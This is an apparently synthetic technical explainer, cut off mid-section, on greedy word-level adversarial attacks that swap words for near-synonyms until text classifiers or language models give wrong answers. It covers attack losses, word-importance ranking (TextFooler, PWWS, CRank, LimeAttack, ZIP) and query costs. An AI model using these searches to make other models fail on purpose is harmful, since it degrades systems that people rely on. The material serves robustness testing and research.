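# Greedy word-level refinement of adversarial prompts

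## What it means to refine a prompt word by word

Greedy word-level refinement of adversarial prompts tests how far a language model's answers depend on the exact words of its input. A program takes a text that the model handles correctly, swaps one word for a near-synonym and checks whether the model does worse. If so, it keeps the swap and moves on to another word; if not, it restores the original word. The program stops when the model gives a wrong answer or when it reaches a fixed limit on edits or trials. Researchers developed the method between about 2016 and 2020 on text classifiers, programs that sort a text into one of a few classes such as "positive review" and "negative review". They now apply it to large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots.

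In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier built on Google's 2018 language model BERT rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changed the rating to negative with 100% confidence, although an English reader would take both sentences as the same praise.

### Target model, attack loss and access

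A *prompt* is the text that someone gives to a model. It often combines an instruction, such as "Decide whether this review is positive or negative", with a sample, such as the review itself. An *adversarial prompt* is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model errs, while a reader would still expect the original answer. If someone replaces "good" with "bad" in a review, the classifier's output will probably change, but that isn't an error because the correct answer has changed too. The *target model* is the model whose errors the search is meant to find.

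Most single edits leave the model's answer as it was, so a search that tracked only the answer would have nothing to go on. It needs a graded number, the *attack loss*, which it tries to lower. The usual choice is the probability that the target model gives to the correct answer,

$$L(x') = F_y(x'),$$

where $x'$ is the edited text and $y$ the correct answer. In the example of the actor, the attack loss starts at 0.99 and one edit brings it close to 0. Papers differ on the sign. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, raise $1 - F_y(x')$ instead, and others raise the model's own training loss, typically $-\log F_y(x')$. For a single text all three put the possible edits in the same order, so the convention here (the search always lowers the attack loss) changes nothing of substance.

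People reuse an instruction on many samples, and then the attack loss has to cover all of them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, pose the problem as finding an edit to an instruction $P$ that makes the model err across a whole dataset. Written with probabilities, for $N$ samples $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, the number to lower is

$$L(P') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_{y_i}([P', x_i]).$$

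Changing one word in the prompt can cause errors on hundreds of samples whose own text is unchanged. However, testing each edit takes $N$ calls to the model, compared with one call for a single text.

The search also depends on what the model returns. With *gradient access*, the tester has the model's internal weights and can compute how the output would shift if each input number changed slightly. With *score access*, the model returns only its probabilities. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) assumes this for TextFooler, the best-known attack of the family. With *label-only access*, the model returns only its final answer. The attack loss for a single text is then either 1 or 0, so it doesn't show whether a failed attempt came close to succeeding. One workaround, taken from work on images, is to train a substitute model to imitate the target's answers and attack the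 substitute, hoping that the result also works on the target. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes this approach but leaves applying it to text for future work.

### Why text is harder to perturb than an image

The study of adversarial inputs began largely with images, where small changes are easy to make. Samanta and Mehta (2017) point out in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* that any value from 0 to 255 is a valid pixel. A tester with gradient access can compute which direction to shift each pixel to increase the model's error, then shift them all slightly and still have a picture that looks unchanged.

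Words can't be changed by small steps along a gradient. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a gradient gives a direction in which to move that list, but only a finite set of lists corresponds to words. Papernot and colleagues used a dictionary of 10,000 words, each a point in a 128-dimensional space that is almost entirely empty. A small step along the gradient lands between these points, so the tester has to jump to an actual word, which may be far away and may mean something else.

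Papernot and colleagues chose the dictionary word that lay most nearly in the direction of the gradient. This changed "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." The classifier took the result for a positive review, but nobody would write that sentence. Restricting the choice to synonyms only partly helps. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that the embeddings of two synonyms may not be close together, and a gradient is only reliable near the point where it is computed. Word-level methods therefore put real words into the text and measure the effect. Where a gradient is available, it can still suggest which words to try.

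### The number of possible edits

Trying real words raises the question of how many versions of a text there are. Suppose it has $W$ words and each has $T$ permitted substitutes. Every position then has $T+1$ options, the original word included, and Yoo and colleagues give the number of altered texts as

$$(T+1)^W - 1.$$

The formula subtracts 1 to exclude the unedited text. For the five words of "Perfect performance by the actor", with ten substitutes each, it gives 161,050 edited versions, and a computer could check them all. For a 40-word prompt with ten substitutes per word, it gives $11^{40} - 1$, or about $4.5 \times 10^{41}$. Checking them all at a million calls a second would take about $10^{28}$ years.

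A *perturbation budget*, the largest number or share of words that the search may change, greatly reduces the number of versions but still leaves too many. If the search may change at most four of the 40 words, about 924 million versions remain. An efficient way to find the best one is unlikely to exist, because Lei and colleagues proved that choosing the best set of at most $m$ replacements is NP-hard for classifiers in general, which means no known method solves every case in reasonable time. A greedy search settles one word at a time and does not go back, so it may miss the best version. For the same 40-word prompt, it needs at most 441 calls: one for the original text, 40 to rank the words, and 400 to try ten substitutes for each.

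### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues split every attack of this kind into a goal, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. TextFooler's four components are as follows.

| Part | What it settles | Choice in TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | When the attack has succeeded | The classifier's label changes |
| Transformation | Which edits the search may propose | Swap a word for one of up to 50 close neighbours in an embedding built for finding synonyms |
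| Constraints | Which edited texts are valid | Same part of speech, a minimum similarity for word and sentence, no change to very common words such as "the" |
| Search | Which edits to try first and which to keep | Words in order of importance, with the most damaging valid substitute for each |

A *constraint* is a rule that an edited text must satisfy. The definition of an adversarial prompt refers to a human reader, but a program cannot ask a person about each of several hundred trial sentences, so it checks constraints instead. Jin and colleagues accept a text $X_{\text{adv}}$ as a valid adversarial example if its prediction differs from that of the original text $X$, so that $F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X)$, and the similarity between the two texts is at least a threshold $\epsilon$, so that $\mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$. Using this formula means assuming, without checking,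 that a person would give the same answer for both texts when the similarity score is high.

The split is useful because each part can be replaced separately. Replacing TextFooler's goal with "every word of the output must change", for example, lets the same attack run against a translation system. The split also helps prevent a common mistake in reading the usual measure, the *attack success rate*, which is the share of attacked texts on which the search makes the target model fail. A high rate may come from a good search or merely from loose constraints, so it is very little evidence about the model unless the constraints are reported too. Yoo and colleagues ran one search against one BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, changing only the source of substitutes and the filters on them, and got success rates of 33.7%, 54.3% and 91.9% in three settings.

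### The whole loop

With the parts in place, the method fits in a few lines.

```
Input: text x, correct answer y, target model F, budgets
 1  x' = x;  best = attack loss of x'
 2  score each word's importance; sort, highest first        (rank)
 3  for each word w in that order:
 4      list possible substitutes for w                      (propose)
 5      drop those that break a constraint                   (filter)
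 6      call F on x' with each remaining substitute for w    (test)
 7      c = the substitute with the lowest attack loss
 8      if loss(c) < best: put c into x'; best = loss(c)     (accept)
 9      else: leave w as it is                               (reject)
10      if F errs on x': return x'                           (stop: success)
11      if a budget has run out: return "none found"         (stop: failure)
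12  return "none found"
```

The *importance score* in line 2 estimates how much the target model's output depends on one word. TextFooler computes it by deleting the word and measuring how the probability changes. The substitutes that remain after line 5 form the *candidate set* for that word. Line 8 is the *acceptance test*, which keeps an edit only if the attack loss falls. The budgets in line 11 are the perturbation budget and the *query budget*, which is the maximum number of times the search may call the target model for one text.

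Suppose a two-class model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90. The top-ranked word has three candidates, which change that probability to 0.93, 0.71 and 0.64. The search keeps the third candidate, so the attack loss is now 0.64. The best candidate for the second word gives 0.66, which is worse, so the search keeps the original word. A candidate for the third word gives 0.41. The other class now has a probability of 0.59, so the model's answer flips and the search stops with two words changed. TextFooler follows the listing, except that when several candidates flip the answer, it takes the one most similar to the original text, even if another would lower the probability further.

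This is *ranked greedy search*, which visits each word once in an order fixed in advance. *Full greedy search* instead tries edits to every word in each round and makes only the best one, so its first round alone takes 400 calls on the 40-word prompt.

### From classifiers to instructions

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) credits Papernot with the first adversarial examples for text. The 2016 experiment attacked a recurrent network, a type of model that reads a text in sequence, using access to its gradients. Changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews of about 71 words made the network misclassify all 2,000 reviews in the training set. The attack had no constraint on meaning or grammar, as the "Excellent wouldn't rent" sentence shows, and the 2016 paper left grammar to future work.

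Samanta and Mehta brought the procedure close to its present form a year later. They ranked words by their contribution to the predicted class, built a pool of substitutes for each, and worked down the list, editing words until the label flipped. On IMDB film reviews, their classifier's accuracy fell from 74.53% to 32.55%. Much of that drop came from a questionable kind of substitute, keywords typical of the opposite class. When the pool held only synonyms and misspellings that happen to be real words, accuracy fell only to 57.31%. One of their printed examples turns "a real winner" into "a real whiner", which a reader could fairly take as a change of opinion. Their loop also made each edit without checking that it had helped.

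TextFooler has that check and the similarity filters, and it needs access only to the model's output scores. It cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words. Attacks of this type are still used on classifiers. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) describes one that takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and tries them from most to least similar until the classifier misclassifies the text or the synonyms run out.

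Researchers began searching over the wording of instructions in order to improve them. *GrIPS* (2022) deletes, swaps, paraphrases and restores phrases in an instruction to find a version that works better. An adversarial search is much the same, but looks for a version that works worse. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) showed how much wording could matter. On a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM 2-L, a 2023 model, scored 71.8% when told "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." It scored only 49.4% with a sentence that combined the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." In the same year, Zhu and colleagues applied seven attacks built for single samples, including TextFooler, to the instructions themselves and produced 4,788 adversarial prompts.

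### Who uses the method, and for what

Most published users of this method are researchers at universities and company laboratories who want to measure robustness, and many of them have no attacker in mind. Zhu and colleagues say they aim to simulate the slips and word choices of ordinary users. A search may seem unnecessary for that purpose, since one can rewrite a benchmark once and test again. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with 23 language models. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by an average of 7.72 percentage points when another model had replaced words with synonyms, compared with 1.64 points for changes in sentence structure. Poor synonyms may explain some of that loss. In one example, Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" becomes a "ladder of necessities", which might also confuse a psychology student. *Brittlebench*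 (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) also applies a fixed list of changes, such as typos and extra spaces, and finds that a single type of change alters the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

Fixed rewrites estimate how well a model handles typical variation, while a search looks for the wording that causes the most damage. There is evidence that these two measures differ. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares random substitutions with ones chosen by HotFlip, a gradient-guided attack, at the same positions in the text. The chosen substitutions did more damage in all six models tested, whether 5% or 30% of the text was changed. This result carries over to synonym search only by analogy, because HotFlip uses gradients and replaces tokens, the word fragments that models process. A valid adversarial prompt proves that the model can fail on that text, but a search that finds none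 may have missed one.

Word-level refinement can also locate brittle wording. The importance scores and accepted edits identify particular words that whoever maintains an instruction can rewrite. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) also looks for brittle wording, but instead of searching, it replaces 10% of the words in one component of a prompt at a time, such as the sentence that assigns the model a role. *SECA* (2025) searches among whole prompts with the same meaning for those that lead a model to state falsehoods.

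The edited texts can also serve as training data, and the software from Morris and colleagues supports this in two ways. In data augmentation, the program adds altered copies of existing examples to the training set, using the transformation and the constraints but no search against the model. In adversarial training, the program attacks the model during training, replaces the original texts with the resulting ones, and repeats the attack periodically so that the examples target the model's current weaknesses. An efficient search matters most in adversarial training, since the program may have to attack every training text several times.

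## Ranking words by importance

A ranked greedy search visits each word only once, so the order determines which words it edits before the budget runs out. If the perturbation budget allows four edits in a 40-word prompt, a poor order can use all four on words that hardly affect the answer. The ideal order would rank words by how far the attack loss falls when the best permitted substitute replaces each one. Measuring this takes a model call for every candidate substitute, so most methods rank words by a measure that takes less computation.

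### Deletion, masking and gradients

TextFooler scores each word by deleting it. With $x_{\setminus i}$ for the text without its $i$-th word, Jin and colleagues define the importance score as

$$I(w_i) = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i}),$$

provided that the model still gives the correct answer $y$. If the deletion flips the answer to another class $y'$, they add the amount that this class has gained:

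$$I(w_i) = \big[F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})\big] + \big[F_{y'}(x_{\setminus i}) - F_{y'}(x)\big].$$

Ranking a text of $W$ words this way costs $W$ calls, plus one for the unedited text.

In a two-class model, the extra term doesn't change the order. A deletion that flips the answer pushes the correct class below 0.5, so it already scores higher than any deletion that leaves the answer unchanged, and the extra term only doubles its score. With three classes, the term can change the order. Suppose the model starts at 0.50 for the correct class and 0.30 and 0.20 for the other two. Deleting one word gives 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, so the answer doesn't change and the word scores 0.14. Deleting another word gives 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, which flips the answer. The correct class loses only 0.10, but the second class gains 0.15, so this word scores 0.25 and the search visits it first.

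TextFooler ranks all the words before it filters out the very common ones, which it is not allowed to change, so it uses a model call on each of those too.

A close variant keeps the word's place but fills it with a token that the model treats as unknown. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, call the resulting drop the word's *saliency*:

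$$S(w_i) = F_y(x) - F_y(\hat{x}_i),$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the text with the $i$-th word unknown. The cost is again $W$ calls. Deletion moves every later word one place forward, while masking leaves the length and the positions as they were. Chen and Liu (2021), in *CRank*, give an example from SST-2, a set of short passages from film reviews. Their classifier was a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for telling patterns in short runs of words. It had a confidence of 0.96 in its label for "or doing last year's taxes with your ex-wife". Masking "taxes" lowered this to 0.71, masking "year's" to 0.84 and masking "ex-wife" to 0.88, so the scores are 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08.

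A tester with gradient access can score all the words at once. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th word, the gradient norm is

$$I(w_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(x) \rVert,$$

the length of the vector that describes how the attack loss responds to small shifts in that embedding. One forward pass through the model and one backward pass give the score of every word, however long the text. Jin and colleagues call the ranking trivial in this setting. However, the norm has no sign, so a high value may belong to a word that is holding the correct answer back. It also describes small shifts, whereas a substitution is a jump to another point.

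### Probability weighted word saliency

None of these rules looks at the substitutes. A word may matter a great deal while all its synonyms have the same effect on the model as the word itself. The method of Ren and colleagues, PWWS for short, therefore tries the synonyms before it settles the order. For each word it finds the synonym that lowers the probability of the correct answer most, always starting from the original text, and records the size of that drop:

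$$\Delta P_i^* = \max_{w' \in C(w_i)} \big[F_y(x) - F_y(x_{i \to w'})\big].$$

Here $C(w_i)$ is the candidate set and $x_{i \to w'}$ is the text with $w'$ in place $i$. The method then multiplies this drop by a weight computed from the saliencies:

$$H(w_i) = \frac{e^{S(w_i)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{W} e^{S(w_k)}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*.$$

The fraction is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. PWWS sorts the words by $H$ and substitutes the chosen synonyms one at a time until the label changes. In a text with three replaceable words, the calculation might run as follows.

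| Word | Saliency $S$ | Softmax weight | Best drop $\Delta P^*$ | Score $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.388 | 0.05 | 0.019 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.318 | 0.25 | 0.080 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.294 | 0.10 | 0.029 |

Saliency alone would give the order A, B, C. PWWS gives B, C, A, because the best synonym for A barely helps.

The example also shows that the saliencies have little effect on the ranking. Two saliencies in the same text can differ by at most 1, since each is the same starting value minus a probability. One softmax weight can therefore be at most $e \approx 2.7$ times another, and a more typical gap of 0.2 gives a ratio of 1.22. But the best drops can easily differ tenfold, so in practice $H$ ranks words mostly by the drop that a real substitute causes. Ren and colleagues did not test ordering by $\Delta P^*$ alone, so it is unknown how much the saliency weight adds.

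Trying every synonym in advance takes many model calls. With $T$ candidates per word, PWWS makes $W(T+1)+1$ calls before its first replacement, compared with $W+1$ for deletion. It makes up part of this difference later, because it has already chosen the synonyms and needs only one call to check each replacement.

### How much the order matters

Ren and colleagues compared three orders for replacing words, taking all synonyms from WordNet. The searches went in reading order, by saliency or by PWWS, and all chose the most damaging candidate for each word. The targets included CNNs that read words or single characters, and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. AG's News sorts news articles into four topics, and Yahoo! Answers sorts questions into ten. Each cell in the table gives the model's accuracy after the attack, with the share of words replaced in brackets.

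| Data and model | Before attack | Reading order | Saliency | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-CNN | 86.55% | 10.00% (15.06%) | 9.64% (14.38%) | 5.50% (3.81%) |
| IMDB, two-way LSTM | 84.86% | 3.57% (4.34%) | 3.93% (4.68%) | 2.00% (3.38%) |
| AG's News, character-CNN | 89.70% | 58.50% (26.46%) | 62.45% (21.94%) | 56.30% (18.93%) |
| AG's News, word-CNN | 90.56% | 60.70% (20.28%) | 59.70% (20.21%) | 56.72% (16.76%) |
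| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 92.00% | 62.50% (37.14%) | 62.50% (39.75%) | 53.00% (35.10%) |
| Yahoo! Answers, word-CNN | 96.01% | 69.15% (30.06%) | 66.67% (30.42%) | 57.71% (25.43%) |

PWWS did best in every row and replaced the fewest words. For the word-CNN on IMDB, where reviews average 326 words, it changed roughly 12 words per review, while replacing words in reading order changed about 49. Ranking by saliency alone hardly justified the model calls it required, since it did worse than reading order on two of the six models and tied on a third.

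The comparison also includes a gradient method, which left the word-CNN with 37.43% accuracy on IMDB. That method uses the gradient to estimate which synonym will do the most damage, so its poor result isn't evidence against ranking words by gradient norm.

One published example shows where the advantage can come from. For a negative IMDB review, reading order needed 19 replacements to flip the word-CNN. PWWS needed only one, which put a "7" into the reviewer's rating of "1/10". Reading order reached the same rating only after 17 other changes. Besides synonyms, PWWS allows a name or number to be replaced with another of the same type that is frequent in texts of other classes, and a reader could well take a new rating as a new verdict. A good order puts the most damaging candidates early, including any that should have been excluded from the candidate set.

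Searching words in reading order does surprisingly well here partly because the published procedure has no perturbation budget, so the search can continue until it reaches the influential words. Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words constant when they compared random and ranked word selection in TextFooler attacks on BERT. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy after the attack was 68.3% with random selection and 11.5% with ranking. On AG's News, the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%.

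Most of that gap disappears when a search in random order is allowed to continue. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, attacked BERT on IMDB with WordNet synonyms. Random order succeeded on 90.5% of texts, compared with 96.4% for their own ranking, but it changed 13.3% of the words instead of 7.5%. Ranking therefore mainly reduces the number of edits, and it greatly raises the success rate only when a tight budget would otherwise stop the search.

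### Rankings that need fewer calls

Deletion and masking spend a call on every word of every text, even if the same word came up in the text before. CRank avoids this by scoring words outside their sentences. It masks everything except the word in question and uses a fixed frame, so that the result holds for any text:

$$I(w) = F_y(m\,m\,m\;w\;m\,m\,m),$$

where $m$ is a mask. A high score means that the word alone, with three masks on either side, is enough to make the model favour the class $y$. The program stores the score and looks it up the next time the word appears, so the cost per text falls as the store fills up.

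Chen and Liu report that, across three datasets and two models (a CNN and an LSTM), CRank cut the average number of calls per successful attack from 102 to 25, while the average success rate fell from 66.87% to 65.91%. The change in success rate varied widely by dataset, falling from 73.17% to 62.79% on IMDB but rising from 51.53% to 59.37% on AG's News. This may be because single words often reveal a news topic, whereas the sentiment of a long review depends on how words combine. CRank gives "funny" the same score in "very funny" and "not funny". Chen and Liu edited characters instead of substituting synonyms, for example by inserting an invisible character so that the model no longer recognised the word. Such edits suit a ranking based on masks, so the results may not carry over to synonyms.

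Maheshwary and colleagues keep the words in context and save calls on the synonyms instead. Their score has the same shape as that of PWWS:

$$I(w_i) = \alpha_i \cdot P_i.$$

The first factor, $\alpha_i$, is an attention weight, a number that some networks compute to decide how much each word should contribute to the result. It comes from a separate model, trained on Yelp reviews when the target handles IMDB and the other way round, so it costs no calls to the target. The second factor, $P_i$, estimates the largest drop that any synonym achieves without testing them all. The program writes out every permitted version of the text with the $i$-th word replaced and converts each version into a vector $u$ with a sentence encoder. It then groups similar vectors by *locality-sensitive hashing*. For a random vector $r$, each version gets the bit

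$$h_r(u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r \cdot u \ge 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Five random vectors give each version a five-bit code, and versions with the same code share a bucket. If the vectors of two versions lie at an angle $\theta$, they agree on one bit with probability $1-\theta/\pi$ and on all five with probability $(1-\theta/\pi)^5$, which is about 75% at 10 degrees. To reduce the chance of separating similar texts, the program repeats the hashing 15 times with new random vectors and keeps the round with the fewest buckets. It then tests one random version from each bucket, and $P_i$ is the largest drop in these tests.

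Against BERT on IMDB, this method averaged 563 calls per text, compared with 1,584 for PWWS. Its success rate was slightly lower (96.4% versus 97.5%), and it changed a larger share of the words (7.5% versus 5.2%). It made about a third fewer calls than TextFooler on IMDB reviews. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs with about ten words per text, the reduction was only 12% for BERT and 16% for an LSTM, because ranking the words in short texts takes few calls to begin with.

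A third way to reduce calls to the target is to reuse the record of past attacks. A search makes hundreds of failed attempts for each success, and *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (Li and Yang, 2022) uses them to train a logistic regression, a simple model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from weighted inputs. The regression predicts whether an edited text flipped the target's label, and its coefficient $\beta_w$ serves as the importance of the word $w$. The first attack still needs an ordinary ranking, but ranking the words in later texts requires no calls.

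With only this change to TextFooler, the average number of calls on IMDB fell from 1,134 to 430. BERT's accuracy after the attack was slightly lower, at 12.1% instead of 13.6%, but the search changed 8.7% of the words instead of 6.1%. The texts average 215 words, so deletion accounts for only about 216 of the original calls, and removing it can't explain the full reduction of 704. The learned order must also have reduced the number of wasted trials of substitutes, although Li and Yang give no breakdown. Their coefficients describe how often a word took part in a successful attack, which is more useful for the search than how much the prediction depends on the word.

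*Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) ranks words without using the target, even for the first text. It trains a substitute model on texts from a similar domain, such as restaurant reviews when the target classifies film reviews. One part of the substitute learns to select a small set of words from which another part can predict the label, and the values used to make that selection become the importance scores. This works only to the extent that the target relies on the same words as the substitute.

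### Ranking with only the final answer

The deletion score is of little use under label-only access, because removing one word rarely changes the model's answer and so nearly every word scores zero. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues) instead masks several words at once and then works out which of them made the difference. The technique comes from LIME, a method for explaining the predictions of models whose inner workings are hidden.

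For a text of $W$ words, LimeAttack makes $W$ copies, masks a random selection of words in each and asks the target for its answers. It codes an answer as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It then looks for a linear formula that predicts these answers from the words left in each copy:

$$g(x') = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{W} \theta_i \, z_i(x'),$$

where $z_i(x')$ is 1 if the $i$-th word is still there and 0 if a mask covers it. The best values of $\theta$ are those that minimise

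$$\sum_{j=1}^{W} \pi_j \big(\hat{Y}_j - g(x'_j)\big)^2 + \Omega(\theta).$$

Here $\hat{Y}_j$ is the coded answer for the $j$-th copy, and $\Omega$ penalises the number of non-zero coefficients. The weights $\pi_j$ are meant to favour copies close to the original. As printed, they have almost no effect, because the distance is at most 1 and the kernel width is 25, so every weight is between 0.998 and 1. The coefficient $\theta_i$ is the importance of the $i$-th word. If the model tends to answer correctly when "wonderful" is visible and wrongly when it is masked, "wonderful" gets a high coefficient.

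The estimate is rough because the method fits $W+1$ unknowns to $W$ yes-or-no answers and uses the penalty to select one of the many solutions. Even so, using it to rank words instead of ordering them randomly raised the attack success rate against BERT from 30.1% to 39.3% on short film reviews and from 32.1% to 36.5% on SST-2, with a limit of 1,000 calls and at most 10% of the words changed. The same group found no significant advantage over deletion when the attack has access to scores, since the probability already shows the effect of removing a single word.

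For the 40-word prompt with ten candidates per word, each rule needs the following number of calls before the first substitution, including one call on the unedited text.

| Ranking rule | Calls to the target model |
|---|---|
| Deletion or unknown token | 41 |
| Gradient norm | 1, plus a backward pass |
| PWWS | 441 |
| CRank | 1 to 41, depending on how many scores it has stored |
| Attention with hashing | 41 to 401, depending on the number of buckets |
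| Coefficients learned from earlier attacks | 1, after the first text |
| LimeAttack | 41, returning labels only |

### Where rankings mislead

Deletion measures the effect of removing a word, but the search replaces words. A team's name may be what marks an article as sports news, but it has no synonym, so its high score doesn't help the search. Maheshwary and colleagues add that removing a word changes the meaning of the text, so it is unclear whether the drop in probability comes from the loss of that word or from the altered text. PWWS and the hashing method largely avoid these problems by testing real substitutes, so they need more calls than deletion on texts with many synonyms.

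A fixed order also treats words as if their effects added up. In the example about taxes, the top two words are "taxes" and "year's", with scores of 0.25 and 0.12. If the effects added up, masking both would lower the confidence from 0.96 to 0.59, which is close to the measured 0.62. Masking "taxes" and "ex-wife", the lowest-scoring of the three words, should then give 0.63, but it gives 0.49, which flips the answer in this two-class model. A search limited to the two top-ranked words misses this pair and fails on the sentence.

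Chen and Liu rank the remaining words again after each edit. This raised the average success rate across their datasets from 66.87% to 78.30%, but it also raised the average number of calls per successful attack from 102 to 253. Repeated ranking adds few calls for short texts. On SST-2, it took 27 calls instead of 23 and raised the success rate by five points. On the longer IMDB reviews, it took 569 calls instead of 233 and raised the success rate by 11 points.

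Methods that borrow their scores from another model have a further problem because the two models may depend on different words. The evidence is mixed. Borrowed attention weights helped Maheshwary and colleagues attack BERT with IMDB reviews, where they succeeded on 94.0% of texts when attention alone set the word order for edits and on 90.5% when the order was random. But texts edited to fool one model often fail to fool another. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT the edited IMDB reviews that had fooled their CNN, it classified 90.2% of them correctly. That result depends on the choice of substitutes as well as the choice of words to replace, so it only suggests that the rankings differ.

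### Which words matter in zero-shot prompts

Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) compare models more directly in *Think or Step-by-Step?*, which studies instructions instead of samples. They took seven well-known zero-shot prompts, which tell a model how to approach a task without giving worked examples, including "Let's think step-by-step." and "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". For each word, they asked GPT-4 for synonyms and related words, and also tried leaving the word out. They filtered the altered prompts for grammar and a loose minimum of similarity, which left about nine per word.

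Their importance score, called ZIP, is the average rate at which these alterations change the model's answer:

$$\mathrm{ZIP}(w_i) = 100 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} d_t(P, P_{ij}).$$

$P$ is the original prompt, $P_{ij}$ is its $j$-th alteration at word $i$, $k$ is the number of alterations and $N$ is the number of problems. For questions with a definite answer, $d_t$ is 1 if the two prompts lead to different answers on problem $t$ and 0 otherwise. For translation, $d_t$ is the difference in BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation. With 150 problems per dataset, a ten-word prompt takes about 13,600 calls, which is far too many for ranking words inside a search but acceptable for a one-off study.

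The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, all released in 2023 or 2024. They ran with some randomness, so an answer could change even if the prompt did not. Gohari Sadr and colleagues therefore also ran the original prompt repeatedly, and counted a word as important only if altering it changed the outputs significantly more than chance would.

The first test of the score used 20 simple prompts where the key word was obvious, such as "green" in "Say the word green". On GPT-4o mini, ZIP ranked the key word first in 90% of cases. LIME, using 50 randomly masked copies of the prompt, did so in 60% and sometimes ranked words like "Print" or "The" first instead. LimeAttack uses only as many copies as there are words, so its rankings of short instructions could be even less accurate.

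In the real prompts, the important word depended on the task. For "Let's think step-by-step." on GPT-4o mini, it was "step-by-step" on the algebra problems of AQUA-RAT and the school mathematics of GSM8K, but "think" on common-sense questions from the Big Bench collection. In the translation prompts, "translation" and "refine" ranked highest. Nouns made up 47.4% to 65.9% of the important words, depending on the model. The important words also differed between models, so a ranking computed on one model is an unreliable guide to another, even for a three-word prompt. On the common-sense questions, both GPT models had a single important word in the step-by-step prompt, while Llama 2 and Mixtral had two or three. The GPT models' important words were also closer to those chosen by 15 people whom the researchers asked to pick the words that mattered most.

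The scores were much higher on difficult tasks. "Step-by-step" scored 28.44 on AQUA-RAT, where GPT-4o mini solved 68.26% of the problems, and only 5.83 on GSM8K, where it solved 91.59%. Gohari Sadr and colleagues conclude that instructions have more influence when the task is hard. Part of the difference may be noise, because low-confidence answers change more often whatever the prompt. The scores for one AQUA-RAT prompt suggest this. "Description", "ignore" and "irrelevant" all scored between 30.3 and 30.7, which is unlikely for words with such different roles unless something common to all of them produced most of the score.

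ZIP also counts changed answers, whether or not they are wrong. "Step-by-step" had the highest score in the "deep breath" prompt on both mathematics sets, yet in one case removing it made GPT-4o mini more accurate. An adversarial search that began with this word might therefore make some edits that help the model. In another case, replacing "irrelevant" with "unrelated" in "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information in the problem description" led the model to overlook numbers written as words and get the sums wrong. An adversarial search aims for such errors, but the importance score alone does not show whether an edit will cause them or improve accuracy.

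## Finding substitute words

Once the search picks a word to edit, it needs replacements to try. A source of related words, such as a thesaurus, supplies a first list, and a series of filters then removes the words that would break a constraint. The quality of the remaining words matters because the search keeps whichever candidate lowers the attack loss most. An antonym often lowers it more than any synonym, so a single antonym in a list of fifty words is quite likely to end up in the text.

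*Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows how four attacks, including the paper's own TAMPERS, changed one sentence about a "good film with a solid pedigree".

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet | good → commodity, behind → bum |
| TextFooler | Adjusted word vectors | good → better, solid → stable, front → newsweek, specifically → concretely, camera → camcorder |
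| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | good → fair, film → positive, front → after, specifically → roughly, camera → canvas |
| TAMPERS | WordNet and HowNet | good → harmless |

Most of these errors follow from how each source finds its words.

### WordNet and words with several senses

WordNet is a dictionary that groups words by meaning instead of spelling. In *Introduction to WordNet*, Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) call each group a *synset*, a set of words that can all express one concept. The synset {board, plank} stands for a piece of lumber, and {board, committee} for a group of people. Where English has no suitable synonym, as with "board" meaning a lodger's meals, the synset holds one word and a short explanation. Each synset that contains a word represents one *sense* of that word.

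WordNet covers nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but not function words such as "the" and "of". Each synset contains only one part of speech. WordNet's entries are *lemmas*, which its glossary describes as usually the base form of a word, so it has an entry for "board" but not for "boards".

Suppose the search wants to replace "boards" in "The carpenter sanded the boards". Using only the three senses above, the lookup goes as follows.

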